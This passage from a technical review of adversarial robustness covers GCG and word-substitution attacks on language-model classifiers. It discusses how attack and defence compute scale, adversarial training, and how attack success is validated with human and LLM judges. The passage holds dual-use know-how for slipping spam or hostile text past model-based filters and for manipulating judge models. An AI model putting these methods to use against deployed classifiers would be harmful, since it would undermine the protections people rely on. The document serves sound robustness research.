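Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a ten-token suffix has around half a million possible single-token swaps. The attack uses the gradient to narrow these to 2,560. A random draw of 128 from that set has a 5% chance of including the best swap and a 72% chance of including at least one from the best 1%. Since the attack repeats the draw many times, a good swap is usually enough.

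Most of the computation goes into checking candidates. By the usual approximation, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes four. One iteration then takes as much computation as 131 forward passes, 128 of which are for checking candidates.

### Larger models are not reliably harder to attack

Howe and colleagues ran this attack on their Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers, which have 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They tested Pythia on all six tasks below and Qwen2.5 on all but PasswordMatch and WordLength. The accuracies shown are the lowest across training runs for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

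| Task | What the classifier decides | Clean accuracy, smallest / largest (%) | GCG iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1 / 95.5 | 10 |
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0 / 99.0 | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 / 99.5 | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 / 96.0 | 2 |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations an assistant is more helpful | 60.9 / 60.9 | 2 |
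| Harmless | In which of two conversations an assistant is more harmless | 59.4 / 68.8 | 2 |

Howe and colleagues chose the number of iterations separately for each task so that success rates would not all be near 0% or 100%. An attack tests 1,280 candidate texts in ten iterations but only 256 in two, so a lower success rate on WordLength than on Spam would not mean that WordLength classifiers are more robust. This difference does not affect comparisons between model sizes on the same task.

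An added suffix can also change the correct answer. This cannot happen in PasswordMatch and WordLength, where the instructions are to ignore everything after the second password or word. For the other four tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand. A sample can miss some changed labels, most plausibly on Helpful and Harmless, where many comparisons are already close. The models were also only around 60% accurate on these two-way choices, so many of their correct predictions were probably lucky guesses, which should be easy to flip.

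Larger models seemed much more robust on IMDB, where the attack's median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. Success rates on Spam showed no steady trend, and the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

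The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Larger models had some advantage on IMDB and Harmless, none on Spam and no obvious one on Helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training dataset, much of it written by larger models, is another reason.

The IMDB trend may not hold outside this experiment. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, attacked three undefended IMDB classifiers using ten iterations and the same suffix length, shortlist and number of candidates. They also tried up to 500 random suffixes per review.

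| Classifier | GCG success (%) | Random suffix success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 97 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 99 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97 | 93 |

With about 100 reviews per model, the differences between the GCG rates are not meaningful, but all three rates are far from 20%. The models come from different families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Still, a classifier with 8 billion parameters was almost completely vulnerable to an attack of the same nominal strength.

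The position of the suffix might explain part of the gap. He and colleagues' classifiers take their answer from the last token of the input, which under attack seems to be the last token of the suffix. In Howe and colleagues' set-up, "Answer:" comes after the suffix. Position mattered in He and colleagues' tests on the Pythia classifier, where ten tokens flipped 97% of reviews when placed at the end, 58% when placed 90% of the way through, and 26% when placed at the start. They reason that earlier tokens can influence the final position only indirectly, through the model's attention to them.

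### More attack compute, more success

The success rate also depends on how long the attack runs, and here the trends are much cleaner. Across models, sizes and attacks, Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with compute. They fitted the success rate $\rho$ to the attack compute $\kappa$ with a straight line on these scales:

$$\log_{10} \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10} \kappa + b.$$

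The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by $2^a$. If $a$ is 1, doubling the compute raises a success rate of 10% to 18%, one of 50% to 67% and one of 90% to 95%. The formula reduces to a power law for the success rate when success is rare, $\rho \approx 10^b \kappa^a$, and to one for the failure rate when failure is rare, $1 - \rho \approx 10^{-b} \kappa^{-a}$. Under this fit, the last few texts take more and more compute to flip, but the success rate keeps approaching 100%.

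Whether larger models take more effort to attack depends on how effort is measured. Attacks on larger Pythia models need more iterations to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes need about the same number. Attacking a larger model always takes more total operations, because each pass through the model takes more. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the compute used for the attack by the compute used to pretrain the model.

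Every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining a model with $N$ parameters took about $1.8 \times 10^{12} N$ operations. One GCG iteration on a 300-token email takes about $79{,}000 N$ operations. Both figures are proportional to $N$, so an iteration uses about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ of the pretraining compute at every model size. A millionth of the pretraining compute for the largest Pythia model is only about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which takes one data-centre GPU roughly a minute.

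Larger models usually had a smaller slope $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less. This held for GCG against Pythia on IMDB, Spam, Helpful and Harmless, but on PasswordMatch and WordLength model size made almost no difference to the slope. BEAST is a query-only attack that builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. On Spam, extra compute helped it more against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

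Success rates rise with the number of iterations, so the low IMDB rate for the largest Pythia model at ten iterations could be much higher at 100. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found the same problem in models that score texts instead of classifying them, where small attack budgets made the models look more robust than they were.

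### Training on attacked texts

Howe and colleagues then tried to make the classifiers more robust through adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts with GCG and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, of which up to 800 came from the pool and the rest were unaltered. When choosing from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and attacks with a high loss.

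Useful examples became harder to find as the models improved, so the attack increased from 8 to 64 iterations during training. The smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which kept total compute roughly similar.

After five rounds of adversarial training, the success rate of a 128-iteration attack fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. The models' resistance extended to longer attacks than those used in training, since the test attack ran for twice as many iterations as the strongest training attack.

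On Spam, a small amount of adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from about half to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of the compute used for pretraining, and the adversarial training used a hundred-thousandth. The training therefore took about ten times as much compute as attacking a single email, but it was done only once.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round required more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this in a preregistered reanalysis of the experiment's public data. Canale measured how much compute each Pythia model needed before the 128-iteration attack succeeded at most 10% of the time on Spam. For models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew in proportion to $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the parameter count, with a 95% interval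 of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger needs about four times the compute for its defence, although it needs around 60% fewer training examples.

The defence used about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model in the analysis and 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for the other tasks were lower, at 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength, though the WordLength estimate had a wide interval.

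The training recipe changed with model size, which makes the exponents uncertain. Small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, so their defence may have appeared to need more compute than it did. Among the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The Spam analysis also had only two training runs per size.

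The attack used in training also matters. Howe and colleagues trained some Pythia models on random suffixes and then tested them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Canale found that GCG's success rate stayed above 10% against all of these models, at every size and stage of training. Training on GCG protected models of every size about equally well against the weaker BEAST attack.

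Another possible defence is to reject texts with unusually high perplexity. Howe and colleagues checked this on 21 texts attacked with BEAST. The suffix raised the highest perplexity within the text in only 2 cases and the average perplexity in 9. Ordinary texts varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have blocked many harmless ones or let many attacks through. GCG doesn't optimise its suffixes for fluency, so a filter might catch more of them, but Howe and colleagues did not report testing this.

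### Moving the string to another position

The adversarially trained models were trained only on attacks at the end of a text. To test whether their robustness generalised, Howe and colleagues put the ten optimised tokens 90% of the way through the text instead. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam. Small ones improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the new position on Spam, but not on the harder Harmless task.

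When the attack added tokens at the start of the text, no model reliably resisted it. This result comes from a single training run because the attack takes a lot of compute. With a suffix, the program can process the original text once and reuse the result for every candidate, but with a change at the start, it must process the whole text again each time.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different defence, training a Pythia classifier to resist disturbances near the end of the text. Attack success on IMDB fell from 97% to 26% for suffixes, from 58% to 34% for tokens placed 90% of the way through the text, and only from 26% to 24% for tokens at the start.

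A low success rate after adversarial training may therefore hold only for the position used in training. An attacker can choose where to put the string, so a tester should report the highest rate across positions. The suffix will often give the highest rate on an undefended model, but it may not on a model trained on suffixes.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

Extra compute helps both attackers and defenders, so Howe and colleagues asked which side gains more. For each Pythia and Qwen2.5 model, they worked out how much compute per text an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the model has received different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted this against the compute used for defence, with both on logarithmic scales.

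A slope of 1 on this plot would mean that when the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker has to double the attack compute to keep the same success rate. All the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker facing a defender that doubles its compute needs only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles its compute, the success rate rises. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used BEAST or moved the tokens away from the end.

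The slope describes growth, though, not which side uses more compute today. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every text. The 2% target is also met by flipping only the easiest texts, about ten of the 500 in the test set, so these curves give little indication of the compute needed to flip a typical email. The target might matter to a spammer who needs only one message in 50 to get through, but not to someone with a single important message.

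For the same amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack, so their curves of attack compute against defence compute lay higher. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model would take more compute than defending it, even though the slope of each model's curve stays below 1.

Canale's exponents are consistent with this. The compute needed for a 128-iteration attack grows in proportion to the number of parameters, $N$, while the compute needed to defend against it on Spam grew only as $N^{0.60}$. A tenfold increase in size would then require ten times as much compute for the attack and four times as much for the defence. But Canale's analysis covers only one attack on one model family, up to 2.6 billion parameters. Extending it to much larger classifiers assumes that attackers won't find anything better than GCG.

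## When a flipped prediction is a real error

A flipped prediction is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. It usually does when an attack adds a suffix, because the original text is still there. An attack that replaces words can change the correct label along with the prediction, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. A program can detect a changed prediction by running the classifier again, but it can't check whether the correct label changed, because the dataset has a label only for the original text. Attack software instead limits edits to ones that should preserve the correct label, and counts every flip within those limits as a success. If some of those edits do change the correct label, the success rate makes the model look more fragile than it is.

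### Edits that change the right answer

In the simplest case, which *HotFlip* gives, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the opinion, so a sentiment classifier should change its label. If an attack isn't required to preserve meaning, this change still counts as a success.

Most misspellings leave a text's meaning clear, so a prediction that flips because of one is a real error. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a benchmark of attacked texts. One of its sentences credits a film with a primitive force that seems to "bybble up" from the memory of the combatants. The misspelling changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative, though any reader will see that the word should be "bubble".

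An MNLI pair that Guo and colleagues attacked with GBDA is harder to judge. The first sentence says pesticide concentrations should not exceed the US environmental agency's water-quality criteria where these are available. The second reads "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", and the classifier labelled the pair a contradiction with 98% confidence. When GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", the classifier changed its label to entailment with 86% confidence.

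The edit removed the only negation in the second sentence, so "contradiction" no longer fits. If criteria exist for some pesticides, it is reasonable to say that the assigned value varies. A strict reader might prefer "neutral", but the classifier's new answer is still better than "contradiction", the label used for scoring. Guo and colleagues nonetheless present this as a successful attack that keeps most of the meaning.

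The risk that an edit changes the correct label depends on the task. Changing one word often changes the label in natural language inference, but a news item usually keeps its topic after several changes. For example, GBDA's swap of Turkey for Barcelona made a news item false but did not turn it into business news.

### The four constraints

Morris and colleagues sorted the conditions an altered text may have to meet into four groups and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

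| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it | Common automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Similarity of word embeddings or sentence vectors |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" | Grammar checker, perplexity |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Misspelling several words heavily | Edit distance |
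| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" | A model trained to spot altered text |

In one framework, an attack succeeds only if the altered text fools the model and passes every constraint the attacker has chosen.

The semantic constraint is the one most relevant to the second premise, but the two are only loosely connected. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The Barcelona edit changed the meaning but kept the correct label. Preserving the meaning is therefore a proxy for preserving the label, and a fairly good one for most tasks. Grammatical errors and odd phrasing can make a text less useful to an attacker, but they rarely change its correct label.

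### Where the automatic checks fail

The usual check on a replacement word is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's. Ordinary embeddings are poor at this because they put words that appear in similar contexts close together, and "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same contexts. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It accepts a replacement with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 at an angle $\theta$,

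$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so a minimum similarity of 0.5 permits a distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 permits only 0.45.

A word-similarity check compares two words without looking at the sentence around them. In film reviews, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Each replacement is related to the original word in some other context.

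Attacks such as BERT-Attack and TextGrad take their candidate words from a masked language model. These words are chosen to fit the sentence, and "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does. Wang and colleagues used synonym dictionaries to remove antonyms from BERT-Attack's candidates, and TextGrad uses WordNet. A list of antonyms will exclude "bad" as a replacement for "good", but it may not exclude "dull", which can also make a favourable review unfavourable.

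A sentence encoder takes context into account, and the attack rejects an edit if the encoder's vectors for the original and edited texts have too low a cosine similarity. On a standard benchmark of human similarity ratings, the encoder in TextFooler has a correlation of 0.782 with people's judgements, and a BERT model fine-tuned for the purpose reaches 0.865. The squares of these correlations show that the encoders account for about 61% and 75% of the variation in the ratings. Changing one decisive word in a long text may also barely change the text's vector.

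Grammar checkers and perplexity cannot detect a reversed meaning, since "this was a bad movie" is as grammatical and natural as "this was a good movie". Grammar checkers' results also differ from readers' judgments of grammar. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found that LanguageTool, an open-source checker, flagged errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while readers who saw each one beside its original reported new errors in 40.6%.

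Edit distance is the only one of these measures that a program can compute exactly, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "good" to "bad" takes three character edits, while a faithful paraphrase of a sentence may take dozens.

### What readers made of TextFooler's edits

Morris and colleagues tested how well these checks worked. They took successful examples from TextFooler and from GeneticAttack, another query-only attack that substitutes synonyms. Ten crowd workers rated whether the changes in each example preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

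The wording of the question matters. Earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were, but people tend to call sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. The new ratings were still noisy, with only about five of the ten workers, on average, choosing the most popular of the five answers.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of plural words after "a" or "an", as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

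In a separate test, workers saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews and tried to tell them apart. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered reviews for real ones.

### Tightening the rules

To find limits that matched human judgement, Morris and colleagues asked workers whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity between words to 0.9. They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because workers on average agreed that examples at that threshold kept their meaning. They also rejected any edit that introduced an error LanguageTool could find.

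The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler. The table gives the percentage attack success rate against BERT on five datasets. The last three rows come from an ablation in which Morris and colleagues removed one rule at a time.

| Rules | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original rules | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All three stricter rules | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
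| Stricter rules without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Stricter rules without sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Stricter rules without word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The success rate fell by at least 71 points on every dataset. The word-similarity rule caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though the altered reviews still had to pass the sentence threshold of 0.98. The grammar checker changed the rate by less than two points.

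Average ratings for how well the edits preserved meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, and workers' accuracy at spotting altered MR reviews fell to 58.8%. LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors in the altered texts, but this was guaranteed because the same tool was used to rule out edits that added any.

Strict thresholds block fair edits along with unfair ones, so some of the lost successes were valid. In ten randomly chosen attacks on MR reviews, TextFooler flipped the classifier's prediction nine times. One of its edits turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", which reverses the criticism. Another turned a "passable date film" into a "presentable date film", a much milder change, and the label went from negative to positive. The stricter rules blocked both edits and left one success among the ten.

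Some of the flips that pass the stricter rules are clearly errors. The prediction for a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack CD changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films". Morris and colleagues concluded that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their conclusion applies to the attacks of 2020. A better search could find more flips under the same rules, although a far slower search raised the success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

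### Why this matters for gradient attacks

TextFooler only queries the model, but an attacker with gradients is also limited to the edits that the constraints permit. A more efficient search will find more flipped predictions, both where the edit preserves the text's correct label and where it changes it.

Choosing edits by gradient may favour invalid ones. If a sentiment classifier works well, the replacement that most lowers its "positive" score will often be a negative word, because the classifier has learned to recognise negative words. Testers should therefore take particular care when checking edits with very large estimated effects.

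Changing the rules can affect a gradient attack as much as it affected TextFooler. Word-level HotFlip, with its strict rules and two-word limit, succeeded on only 2% of sentences. Hou and colleagues ran a version of HotFlip on BERT that took candidates from a masked language model and could change up to a quarter of the words, and it flipped the prediction for 56.1% of SST-2 sentences. The victim models and word limits differ, so the wider choice of words explains only part of the gap.

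### Human tests of white-box attacks

Two of the main white-box papers asked people to label the altered texts, and the results could hardly be more different.

For *HotFlip*, at least three crowd workers labelled each of 600 AG News items that the classifier had originally got right. Half were unaltered, and half contained character edits that fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones. With 300 items in each group, a drop of 1.78 points could easily be chance, so nearly all of these flips seem to be real errors. Workers could still recognise the topic partly because the attack could not turn one vocabulary word into another, and a news item usually contains plenty of other clues.

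Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences whose predictions both TextGrad and BAE-R had flipped, and asked four annotators to label the altered versions without seeing the correct label. The annotators' answers matched the original label for 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE-R's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The annotators therefore agreed with the classifier's flipped prediction more often than with the original label, even though TextGrad filters its replacement words. The difference between the two attacks is too small to mean much on 100 sentences.

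Annotators also mislabel some unaltered texts, and a simple model can correct for this. Suppose they label a fraction $h$ of unaltered texts correctly, and a share $v$ of the altered texts have kept their correct label. With two classes, if the annotators are equally accurate on altered texts, the fraction $a$ of their answers that match the original label is

$$a = vh + (1 - v)(1 - h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{a - (1 - h)}{2h - 1}.$$

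Hou and colleagues did not test their annotators on unaltered sentences, but AdvGLUE's annotators averaged 89.2% on SST-2. Using that figure for $h$ gives a valid share of about 42% for TextGrad. Its 93.5% success rate would then mean real errors on about 39% of the sentences it attacked.

That estimate is rough because it assumes that the 100 sentences are typical of TextGrad's successes and that every altered sentence has a clear label. If an edit makes a sentence so vague that annotators have to guess, about half of their answers will match the original label, but an ambiguous sentence does not show that the classifier made a mistake.

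### Comparing nine word-level attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger test with 378 participants. They used nine query-only attacks on sentiment classifiers and chose texts of up to 50 words, spread evenly across different amounts of editing. The table shows how often readers gave a text its original label, and how often they suspected that a computer had altered it.

| Attack | Original label (%) | Suspected alteration (%) |
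|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8 | 21.4 |

The same correction gives a valid share of about 78% for the nine attacks together, 57% for BAE and 96% for TextFooler. The three attacks that take their replacements from masked language models, BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, are all among the four with the lowest shares. TextGrad also takes its candidates from masked language models, which may be why it did so poorly in its own human test.

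Fluency was a poor guide to validity in Hou and colleagues' tests on SST-2. Texts from BAE-R, a version of BAE, were more fluent as measured by perplexity, averaging 287 against 431 for TextFooler, but BAE-R's edits changed the correct label more often.

TextFooler's 85.9% also suggests that Morris and colleagues' rule, which requires workers to agree that the meaning is unchanged, is stricter than it needs to be for sentiment classification. Readers in the later study gave TextFooler's texts only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning, yet usually labelled them as before. An edit can garble a review and still leave it clearly hostile. By the standard of the second premise, most of TextFooler's flips in sentiment classification therefore look like real errors. This may not hold for tasks such as inference, where small changes in meaning matter more.

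### The 90% figure from AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues reported that around 90% of the examples their attacks generated either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the breakdown of their own filtering does not support a figure that high.

They applied two automatic filters before anyone read the texts. An example had to fool two further models besides the one the attack had targeted, and a word-level example could change at most 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. It survived if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original. For five word-level attacks on SST-2, the average share of examples removed at each stage was:

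| Reason for removal | Share of all examples (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5 |
| Changed too many words | 16.0 |
| Too little agreement among annotators | 8.1 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9 |

These add up to about 90%, but annotators saw only 22.5% of the examples and accepted nearly half of those. On the other four tasks, they accepted between 29% and 42%. Those acceptance rates are still poor for the attacks, but far higher than 10%.

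The acceptance rate on SST-2 also depended on the type of edit. It was 78% for TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues used for misspellings, 37% for TextFooler, which replaces words, and about 50% for CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines both types of edit.

Even these rates do not describe all successful attacks. The first filter probably favours invalid examples, because changing "good" to "bad" will change every competent model's answer and the example will pass. The limit on changed words probably favours valid ones. The agreement rule is also strict. If five annotators each label 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly and err independently, fewer than four will be right on about 9% of the sentences, and the rule would reject those. For MNLI, where individual annotators averaged 80.4%, it would reject about a quarter.

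### Attackers who can ignore grammar

An obvious objection to these constraints is that many attackers don't need to meet them. A spammer may not mind bad grammar as long as the message gets through and somebody clicks the link. Morris and colleagues describe people who download an illegally shared PDF knowing that someone has altered it to evade detection, and who don't care as long as they can still read it.

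Morris and colleagues accept this but reply that the right constraints depend on the scenario, and they don't claim that their own settings suit every attack. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker does need correct grammar, and phrasing that looks normal in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. Dyrmishi and colleagues also ask researchers to specify the system and the attacker they have in mind, since a clumsily worded phishing email may get past the filter but fail to convince its reader.

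The objection is sound for grammaticality and non-suspicion, but dropping those rules does little to restore TextFooler's high success rates. In the ablation, the two similarity rules account for almost the whole fall, and TFAdjusted had no separate rule about suspicion. An attacker also needs the altered text to keep its correct label. If hate speech no longer reads as hateful, it doesn't serve the attacker's purpose, and a filter that lets it through has worked properly. But an attacker can accept larger changes in meaning than the crowd workers did, as long as the message still has its intended effect. Misspellings suit such an attacker because they often leave the message readable, even if it looks untidy.

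### Language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so recent studies have started using language models instead. *LBA* (2026), which presents a label-only attack, used GPT-4o to check altered texts that had fooled a BERT classifier. Its score for preserved meaning is apparently the share of these texts that GPT-4o still labelled as before. Across five attacks, the score ranged from 61% to 66% on MR and from 73% to 87% on AG News. Editing again seems to change a text's topic less often than its sentiment. GPT-4o also mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered MR reviews, so some of the apparent changes in meaning are probably its mistakes.

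*perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording texts, instead used a model to judge whether two versions meant the same thing. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was different from and stronger than the model that wrote the rewordings. It assessed 313 pairs three times each. Because a judge might approve any two texts that look alike, the study also measured edit distance. The median ranged from 0.13 for character changes to 0.52 for full rewrites, so the judge was not just approving near-copies. This check is less useful for attacks that change a single word, because the edit distance is small whether the replacement is a synonym or an antonym. The result then depends on whether the judge detects the difference in meaning.

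Judges are also open to attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models and found no model family that was robust to every manipulation. This is a particular problem when the victim is also a language model. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), for example, attacks models that classify texts from an instruction alone, and it still requires adversarial examples to keep their original meaning. If the judge and the victim share a weakness, a harmless edit may mislead both, and the tester will dismiss a real error as a change in meaning. Conversely, a judge that misses a small but decisive word when comparing two versions will approve an invalid flip. The more common mistake will vary with the judge and the attack, so testers need human labels for at least a sample of the altered texts.

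## What gradient access adds over queries alone

Attackers must follow the same rules about meaning and budget whether or not they have the model's parameters. Within those rules, gradients can help them find label flips that a query-only search misses, or find the same flips with less work. In tests on undefended models, the best gradient attack typically has a success rate about five percentage points higher than the best query-only attack. Weaker gradient attacks often do worse than query-only attacks.

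### Why the best white-box attack cannot do worse

Someone who holds the parameters can run any query-only attack on a private copy of the model and get the same answers. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of all query-only attacks that obey some set of rules, and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of all attacks that obey those rules but may also use the parameters. Every attack in $\mathcal{Q}$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$, so

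$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{W}} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examines defences for image classifiers, relies on the same argument. The comparison is fair only if both sides use the same texts, permitted edits and definition of success. The private copy must also include the whole system. If a company runs a spell-checker in front of its classifier, an attacker with only the classifier's weights lacks part of the target.

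The inequality compares the best attack in each set, so it doesn't rank individual gradient attacks against individual query attacks. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran two gradient attacks on the same handwritten-digit recognition network, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, cut accuracy from 98.6% to 60.2%, a success rate of about 39%. With the same access, an attack that took 20 smaller steps cut accuracy to 32.5%, a success rate of about 67%.

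A single attack gives only a lower limit on the share of texts that could be flipped, meaning that the classifier's label changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends running several attacks and counting a text as flipped if any of them succeeds, which can raise that limit. If a gradient attack flips 85 of 100 texts and a query-only attack flips 80, together they flip at least 85 and possibly all 100.

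Image researchers have a standard combination of this kind, AutoAttack. According to *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), it contains several gradient-based attacks and one that needs no gradients, Square Attack. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced that method, recommends it even to testers with white-box access, because it still works when a model's gradients are masked and give the attacker no useful direction. Hou and colleagues think a similar combination would work for text, but did not try combining TextGrad with query-only attacks.

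The guidelines also use the inequality as a check. If a query-only attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. Testers would suspect masked gradients if this happened with an image classifier. A more ordinary explanation for text is that the attack has to turn the gradient into whole-word changes and may do this badly even when the gradient is informative.

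### TextGrad against seven other attacks

Hou and colleagues compared eight attacks on ordinary fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Seven of the attacks could change up to 25% of the words in a text, while GBDA used penalties instead of a fixed limit. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT, in percent. QNLI, another dataset from *GLUE*, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

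| Attack | Uses | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradients | 56.07 | 54.44 | 45.51 | 48.07 | 49.27 |
| TextFooler | Queries | 82.84 | 74.82 | 59.55 | 53.55 | 59.43 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 85.70 | 93.37 | 68.20 | 63.52 | 70.28 |
| BBA | Queries | 85.96 | 82.86 | 60.67 | 60.31 | 74.70 |
| BERT-Attack | Queries | 86.44 | 88.77 | 64.61 | 63.86 | 62.41 |
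| BAE-R | Queries | 86.62 | 87.00 | 65.73 | 62.31 | 67.97 |
| Greedy search | Queries | 87.79 | 88.17 | 60.67 | 67.95 | 60.35 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 93.51 | 94.08 | 71.91 | 70.48 | 74.51 |

TextGrad beat the best query-only attack in 14 of 15 comparisons across five datasets and three models, with leads of 2.5 to 11.9 points. The median difference across all 15 was 5.3 points. Some of the leads are based on few texts. The RTE rates for TextGrad and BAE-R against BERT are consistent with a sample of 178 texts, in which case a six-point gap would be only 11 texts.

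The exception was AG News with BERT, where BBA was 0.2 points ahead of TextGrad. That gap is negligible, but BBA's altered texts were also more fluent, with an average perplexity of 147 against TextGrad's 303. BBA uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing which input to try next. TextFooler takes its replacement words from the same source as BBA but succeeded on only 59% of the same news items, 15 points below BBA. Better query planning probably accounts for much of that difference.

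Of the other two gradient attacks, GBDA beat every query-only attack against BERT on MNLI and RTE but lost to at least one on each of the other three datasets. HotFlip had the lowest success rate of all eight attacks in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

### What the gradient contributed

Attacks that draw on different lists of replacement words are hard to compare, because a longer or looser list makes it easier to find a substitution that changes the classifier's prediction. Hou and colleagues therefore included a greedy search that used TextGrad's method of generating candidates, as did their version of HotFlip. The greedy search ranks the words in a text by querying the model, then tries the candidates for each important word in turn.

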